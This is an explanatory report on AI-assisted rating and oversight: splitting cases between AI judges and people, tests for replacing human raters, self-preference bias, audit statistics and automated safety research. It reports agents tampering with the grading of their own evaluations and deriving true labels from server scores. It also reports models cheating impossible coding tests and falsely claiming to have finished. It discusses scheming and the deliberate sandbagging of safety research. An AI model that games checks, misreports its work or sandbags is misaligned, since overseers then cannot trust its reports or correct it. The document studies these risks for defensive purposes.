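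This result may differ from DeepMind's because the cases were different. The law students saw recommendations on every requirement, and the AI was right on 87 to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement. DeepMind's raters saw only cases where the AI's verdict was close to a toss-up. A law student could also check a recommended payment date by looking at the cited page, whereas a web quotation may be genuine and still not settle the claim. A developer therefore can't assume that help that works across the full set of cases will also work on the difficult ones an AI rater passes to people.

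### When the raters improve

Jain and colleagues ran a third round of experiments with people from the same pool. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Many had practised on this task or on similar ones for other teams, though some of the rise could also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Giving people the low-confidence sentences still raised total accuracy, from 87.7% for the AI alone to 90.3% with unaided raters. Showing the raters quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the total with it was 90.5%. The full report, with its verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy even on average, from 74.1% to 70.0% for individual raters on the 280 sentences, and it reduced the total to 88.9%.

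A likely explanation is that practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations helped them little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The assistance that works best for new raters may therefore be wrong for the same people a few months later. A developer who tests the assistance only once might not notice when it starts to lower accuracy.

### Tests on other tasks

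The method needs an AI rater whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, people who are right on many of those cases, and gold labels to confirm both. Rishub Jain, a lead author at DeepMind, has since led two studies of whether other tasks meet these conditions.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and deception. They corrected the main weakness of the earlier study by choosing thresholds on 40% of the questions and measuring the result on the rest. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority of people were right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the work between them raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points that could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence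 separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The second study, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, deliberately chose tasks on which people and AI both make mistakes, such as spotting lies by an AI or unsafe plans for a robot. It covered 3,957 questions and 416 raters. The researchers describe the room for improvement with two quantities:

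opportunity = share of cases where people are right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of cases where people are wrong and the AI is right

A rule for handing cases from the AI to people beats the AI alone only if it hands over more cases where people are right and the AI is wrong (the opportunity) than cases where the AI is right and people are wrong (the risk). If the rule always picked whichever rater was right, its accuracy would exceed that of the better rater by the smaller of the two groups' shares of all cases.

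For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. The AI alone was right 65.3% of the time, so a perfect rule for choosing which cases to hand over to people would have reached 78.0%. Handing over half the cases at random would lose 1.4 points (half of 12.7 minus half of 15.5). A rule that captured 60% of the opportunity but incurred only 30% of the risk would gain about 3 points.

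The real rules fell far short. Across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human group, they averaged 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI rater. Even that figure is inflated, because the researchers picked the best rule for each combination by its test results. Confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

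Raters who had help from the AI corrected far fewer of its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, a majority of unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time, but this fell to 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from the AI, with reasons. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with help, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Raters with help also recognised fewer of the unsafe robot plans, 81.2% compared with 89.7% without help. The researchers did not record that they assigned people to conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

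These results count against a general claim that dividing the work improves ratings. They count less against DeepMind's finding on fact-checking, where a specially trained model searched the web and gave about 33 usable verdicts per sentence. Neither follow-up tested the kind of help that had worked best, which was quoted evidence without the AI's answers.

A developer can also send uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes. This saves people's time but still depends on the first judge's confidence. That confidence was a poorer guide to the judge's errors when the style of the answers was misleading, and such answers may also fool the second judge.

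All these studies measure how accurate the ratings are, not what a model learns from them. A model in training could learn to produce the kinds of false sentences that the AI rater confidently accepts, since no person would see them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method that goes beyond rating accuracy. It predicts how good a reward model each mixture of human and AI labels would produce, and uses that prediction to decide which comparisons people should label. Its experiments did not include training a language model with that reward.

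### Setting up a divided rating system

1. Collect gold labels for a sample of real cases and split it in two, one part for choosing the threshold and one for testing it. The sample has to be large. With proportions like DeepMind's, 200 sentences would include about 29 low-confidence ones, and people's advantage on them would amount to about three sentences.
2. Have both the AI and unaided people rate the first part, and plot their accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence. If people are not more accurate at any level, handing cases over by confidence will not help.
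3. Choose the threshold on the first part and report the result on the second. As *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out, even this gives no formal guarantee about the error rate among accepted verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a method that does give a guarantee, but it concerns agreement with people and not correctness.
4. Test help on the low-confidence cases only. Assign raters to conditions at random, start with quoted evidence, and split the results as in any other test of help.
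5. Give every condition the same number of ratings per case, and count the answers that the software discards. Shi and colleagues at first had about seven ratings per question from unaided people and three from the others on one data set, and the larger panels made help look harmful. On another, their software rejected 25.8% of unaided answers for formatting and almost none of the answers from one of the assisted groups, which made that help look better than it was.
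6. Have people check a random sample of the AI's confident verdicts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that checking mostly uncertain outputs can under-represent the errors among confident ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends keeping more human ratings for the kinds of case where AI ratings predict them poorly.
7. Keep a group of raters working without help, and compare the others with it again as raters gain practice and whenever the AI rater changes. If unaided raters catch up, remove the help.

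## Keeping human evaluators from being replaced by the systems they check

A divided rating system works only if the people in it reach their own verdicts. Developers can openly hand the rating to an AI because it is cheaper and often better. AI can also replace human judgment without anyone deciding that it should, for instance when raters copy a chatbot's verdict, adopt an AI critique as their own, or lose the ability to tell which answer is right. The records still list these ratings as human, so developers have to look for other signs of replacement.

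### AI feedback by design

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the people who compare answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone cause harm. The model answers harmful requests, uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, then learns to imitate the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices, and training continues as in RLHF. In the original experiments, a model compared answers for harmlessness, while people still compared them for helpfulness.

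Jain and colleagues point out that people then exercise their judgement by writing the rules instead of judging individual answers. Written rules are easy to inspect and change. But an AI rater given a rule to prefer the more accurate answer still has to work out which answer that is. So on factual questions, constitutional training has the same weakness as any other method whose judge has no reference to check against.

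Replacing human evaluators with AI saves a lot of money. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two AI models score 2,000 answers. They estimated that having three people score each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. AI raters are often more accurate too. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. A developer that openly replaces people with AI knows which verdicts came from a model, but it may make the switch without testing the AI on the task in question.

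### A test for substitution

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test for deciding whether to replace human evaluators with an AI. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items that both they and the AI have rated.

1. Leave out one person, say Ana.
2. For each item, compare how well Ana and the AI agree with the remaining people.
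3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the AI's share is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The AI may replace people if it passes against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI ratings. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose that on 100 items the AI does better than Ana on 15, Ana does better on 12, and they tie on 73. The AI does at least as well as Ana on a 0.88 share of the items, and Ana does at least as well as the AI on 0.85. Adding an allowance of 0.1 increases the AI's lead from 0.03 to 0.13, which is 2.5 standard errors, so it passes. If Ana is an expert,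 the allowance of 0.2 would let the AI pass even if it did better on only 8 items and she did better on 16.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' conversations, which is the task closest to rating for RLHF. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour but struggled with shape, so a developer should test each kind of verdict separately, even within one task.

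Many rating projects can't use this version because each person rates only a few items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people rate everything. The test repeatedly draws a small panel of ratings for each item, swaps one human rating for the AI's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, it lets disagreement grow by 10%, so agreement of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, may fall to 0.56. Across 20 data sets and 18 models, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people's agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement to preserve.

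Both tests measure agreement with people, not correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on questions with a fixed set of options, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. An AI can therefore pass by copying people's shared mistakes and fail by correcting them. Suppose three people give identical answers to 100 items, 20 of them wrong, and the AI gets all 100 right. The AI's share is 0.80 and each person's is 1.00, so the AI fails even with the largest allowance. These tests suit questions on which human agreement is the standard. For factual questions, a developer should score both the people and the AI against gold labels.

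### Raters who use chatbots

Hired raters are often paid by the task, so pasting a question into a chatbot saves them time. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of crowdworkers had used a language model to write summaries for them. The study was small, and writing a summary is not the same as rating an answer, but chatbots have since become better and much more common. If raters used the same chatbot at those rates, its users would form a majority in 25 to 44% of three-person panels. On those panels, the developer would be paying for three people's judgments, but at least two would come from the same chatbot.

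Raters agree more often when they copy from the same source, so a developer could mistake copying for an improvement in quality. Better signs of copying are verdicts that arrive faster than anyone could read the material and nearly identical explanations from different people. A developer can also slip in questions that popular chatbots get wrong and a careful person gets right, then look for raters who keep giving the chatbots' wrong answers.

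In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, asking workers not to use language models and making copying and pasting harder cut model use by about half. Paying raters for accuracy on hidden gold-labelled questions discourages careless copying, but it encourages copying if the chatbot is more accurate than the rater. Giving raters approved help, such as quoted evidence, and recording when they use it may work better.

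Raters who secretly use chatbots can also spoil the substitution tests. If they copy their ratings from a chatbot, a similar AI will agree closely with them and pass. Raters for these tests should therefore work under supervision.

### Signing the AI's critique

People can also write their evaluations themselves and still add little to an AI's judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial with one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and 6 is just above. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without a score. Four other people, two of whom never opened the paper, read this critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

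All four found this easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved their work. The narrow range of scores suggests that the critique influenced their judgments, though with only one paper it could be chance.

In an extra step, the AI rated its own critique. It gave the paper an 8 and found no fault in the critique, although it had found faults in all four of the original human reviews. The high score alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because the scores the AI inferred from the human reviews (6, 8, 6 and 8) were also never lower than the reviewers' own. Finding no fault in its own text is stronger evidence, but this is a single case.

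When several people rely on one critique, their errors become related, and a panel loses much of its value. If n raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average rating is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Four raters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 3.1 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth about 1.2.

To see whether evaluators are deferring to the AI, a developer can check whether their scores become more similar once they have its help, and whether their reviews ever raise a point missing from its critique. The developer can also plant a false criticism and count how many evaluators repeat it. Evaluators should record a verdict before they see the critique, so that they form at least one independent opinion, because research they do afterwards tends to confirm what they have just read.

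Wang and colleagues propose that whoever writes a critique shouldn't also give the score, and that a second evaluator should check whether the evidence supports the judgement. That should help when the second evaluator looks at the original work, but in their own trial, two of the four people saw the paper only through the AI's description.

### AI raters that favour their own kind

An AI judge may favor text from a model that is too similar to it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a likely cause of this bias. A model's score for a text depends partly on how probable the text is under that model, and its own writing is highly probable. A similar problem, preference leakage, occurs when a model is trained on another model's text and then judged by that other model or a relative of it.

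The news report draws on Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models. A model that prefers its own answer might be right to do so, so the researchers compared answers of similar quality. The 20 models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equal. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Self-preference is the difference between two shares:

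share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − share in which it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own

For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, this was 74.1% − 43.4%, or 30.7 points in its own favour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 19.3% − 42.2%, or 22.9 points against itself. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no significant bias. Models that wrote better answers were not clearly fairer judges, so a developer can't solve the problem just by choosing a stronger model.

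A weakness of the method is that two AI judges decided which answers were equal. If they underrated LongCat's answers, LongCat's preference for its own answers was partly justified. On cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult, three experts agreed with the AI judges 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal. The study also did not separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of related models, which matters more when a developer uses last year's model to rate this year's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), an earlier study, supports the idea of inherited preferences and reports that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training data affect the bias.

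To detect the bias, a developer can compare how often the AI rater accepts wrong answers from related models and from unrelated ones. To reduce it, the developer can use a rater from another company, although companies train on much of the same text. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models by having each one choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. Asking the rater to reason before choosing sometimes made the bias worse.

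### When experts can no longer supply the answer

Several of these checks depend on gold labels, which experts in some fields are already struggling to provide. Wang and colleagues list ten criteria by which reviewers judge research papers. By their classification, reviewers have fairly reliable evidence for only one criterion when they decide, which is whether the paper reports everything it should, and they have none for novelty or importance. A developer can watch for this difficulty by checking whether experts disagree more often, take longer, or change their minds after hearing a colleague or reading the AI's argument.

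Some substitutes remain, such as checking a forecast against what happens or using a program to check a proof that no person could read. For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only specialists can judge, and finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. Planted errors, as in the critique experiments, also remain useful, although people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they think of.

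A reference is also useless if the model can tamper with it. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account of AI agents interfering with the grading of their own evaluation in July 2026. The basic defence is to keep the grading system out of the agents' reach, but how well this works depends on the set-up. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents worked out true labels from the scores a server returned. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the data for the final test.

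### Automating the research on oversight

Developers are starting to use AI agents for research on how to keep AI safe, including research on oversight itself. People would then depend on AI both for the verdicts and for the methods of checking them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Before releasing a new model, developers need a sound estimate of the chance that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. Under the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to produce this estimate for the next.
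2. Nobody can measure scheming directly, because it would be too dangerous to put the model where it could do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers use stand-ins such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge how much these prove.
3. Someone also has to combine many results whose errors may be related.
4. People make systematic mistakes in both kinds of judgement. Agents that learn from people's feedback will make such mistakes too, and human reviewers will miss them.
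5. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Here, the mistake might come to light only after a dangerous model is in use.

The third step can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose researchers start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.02%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to a single study, the odds are only 8 to 1, and the risk is 11%. Treating them as independent would then understate the risk, even if no study contained a mistake.

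Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make errors harder to catch. Copies of one model share their blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone can read closely. They may also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Eventually, their arguments may be too unfamiliar for people to follow.

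Much of this is a prediction, and the evidence from current models concerns cruder faults. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These faults are fairly easy to detect, so they show that agents misreport their work but not that reviewers will miss it.

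Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide more direct evidence about research judgement. In *TASTE*, they asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time at first, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they felt sure about. Baig et al. then kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and estimate human agreement on these at 77%.

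The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of these pairs. Guessing would score 50%, give or take about 5 points, so even this result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. The test has only 92 pairs, so it can't reliably rank the models.

This comparison favors people, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs on which people had firm and clearly different opinions. The labels also record which proposals researchers prefer, not which would succeed. A model that disagreed with the labels could be right, but nobody has a reference to check it against. For now, the results give developers no good reason to let a model choose the direction of safety research on its own.

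Bowkis and colleagues don't consider deliberate sabotage, but an agent could also deliberately do worse safety research than it can. A developer can check for this by describing the same task once as safety research and once as research to make models more capable, then comparing the quality of the results. Because the task is the same, lack of ability can't explain a difference in quality.

There is also good evidence for automation. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures in small models. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

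The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic adds that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that have public benchmarks partly because of Bowkis and colleagues' warning, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agents can search for a method when a benchmark measures success, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The experiment also used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the Claude Opus 4.8 agents' code for cheating. A second monitor from another model family, or people reading a random sample of the code, would be a more independent check.

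### Whether to let AI rate alone

The case for removing people from routine rating is strong, because AI raters are cheap, consistent and often more accurate than people. Adding a person doesn't always help. In the two studies that followed DeepMind's experiment, dividing the work between people and AI brought little or no gain, and raters who saw the AI's answers caught fewer of its mistakes. A person who approves everything adds expense and makes the process seem safer than it is.

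Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping human evaluators anyway. One is that people and AI make different errors, so it would be harder for a model in training to fool both. In the study that used Claude Sonnet, the errors did differ, but the available rules for choosing cases failed to exploit the difference. This reason could also disappear as AI raters improve, so it justifies keeping people only on tasks where a recent test shows a benefit.

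When the question is what people want, their own answer is the standard, so their authority doesn't depend on being more accurate than an AI. An AI may learn to predict what people want well, but checking its predictions still requires asking them, and Jain and colleagues expect their wants to keep changing. This argument doesn't settle who should rate factual claims, or make a few dozen contractors a fair sample of the public. Omar and colleagues warn that an AI can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, so they propose testing each group separately.

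The last reason is trust, because an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but societies have long guarded against it with measures such as separating duties and requiring a second signature. How much this protects the ratings depends on whether the people can recognise a bad verdict and have the power to reverse it. They have neither the ability nor the power if they work from the AI's summary.

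Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

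The article applies to high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't generally cover the ratings a company collects to train a chatbot. It also sets no limit on how many wrong outputs an overseer may let through. A company that wants to show its oversight is effective would need its own measurements.

### Auditing the AI's verdicts

A developer who lets an AI do most of the rating can have people check a random sample. Suppose they check 300 verdicts and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives

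p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the audit finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

This assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only a share s, the limit becomes 0.99% divided by s.

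| Share of errors auditors recognise | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 36.7% | 2.7% |
| 20.6% | 4.8% |

The last two shares, from the study by Shi and colleagues, measure how often a majority of raters was right on questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, first without the AI's answers and then with them. Auditors should therefore reach their own verdicts before they see the AI's.

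To estimate s, a developer can secretly mix wrong verdicts into the sample. If auditors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, s is about 60%, but with so few errors it could plausibly be as low as 46%, which would raise the limit to 2.2%. The limit should be higher still if the AI's real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones. If auditors would never recognise a certain kind of error, a larger sample won't reveal it, so the developer needs another way to verify those answers, such as a later outcome or a mechanical check.

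The overall error rate can also be low while the rate in one subject is high. If the 300 verdicts cover ten subjects equally, each subject has only 30, and finding no errors among 30 shows only that the subject's error rate is below about 10%. For training, the developer should separately sample the verdicts that accept an answer, because a wrong answer that the AI accepts earns a reward. The developer also has to draw new samples as training goes on, because the model's answers keep changing.
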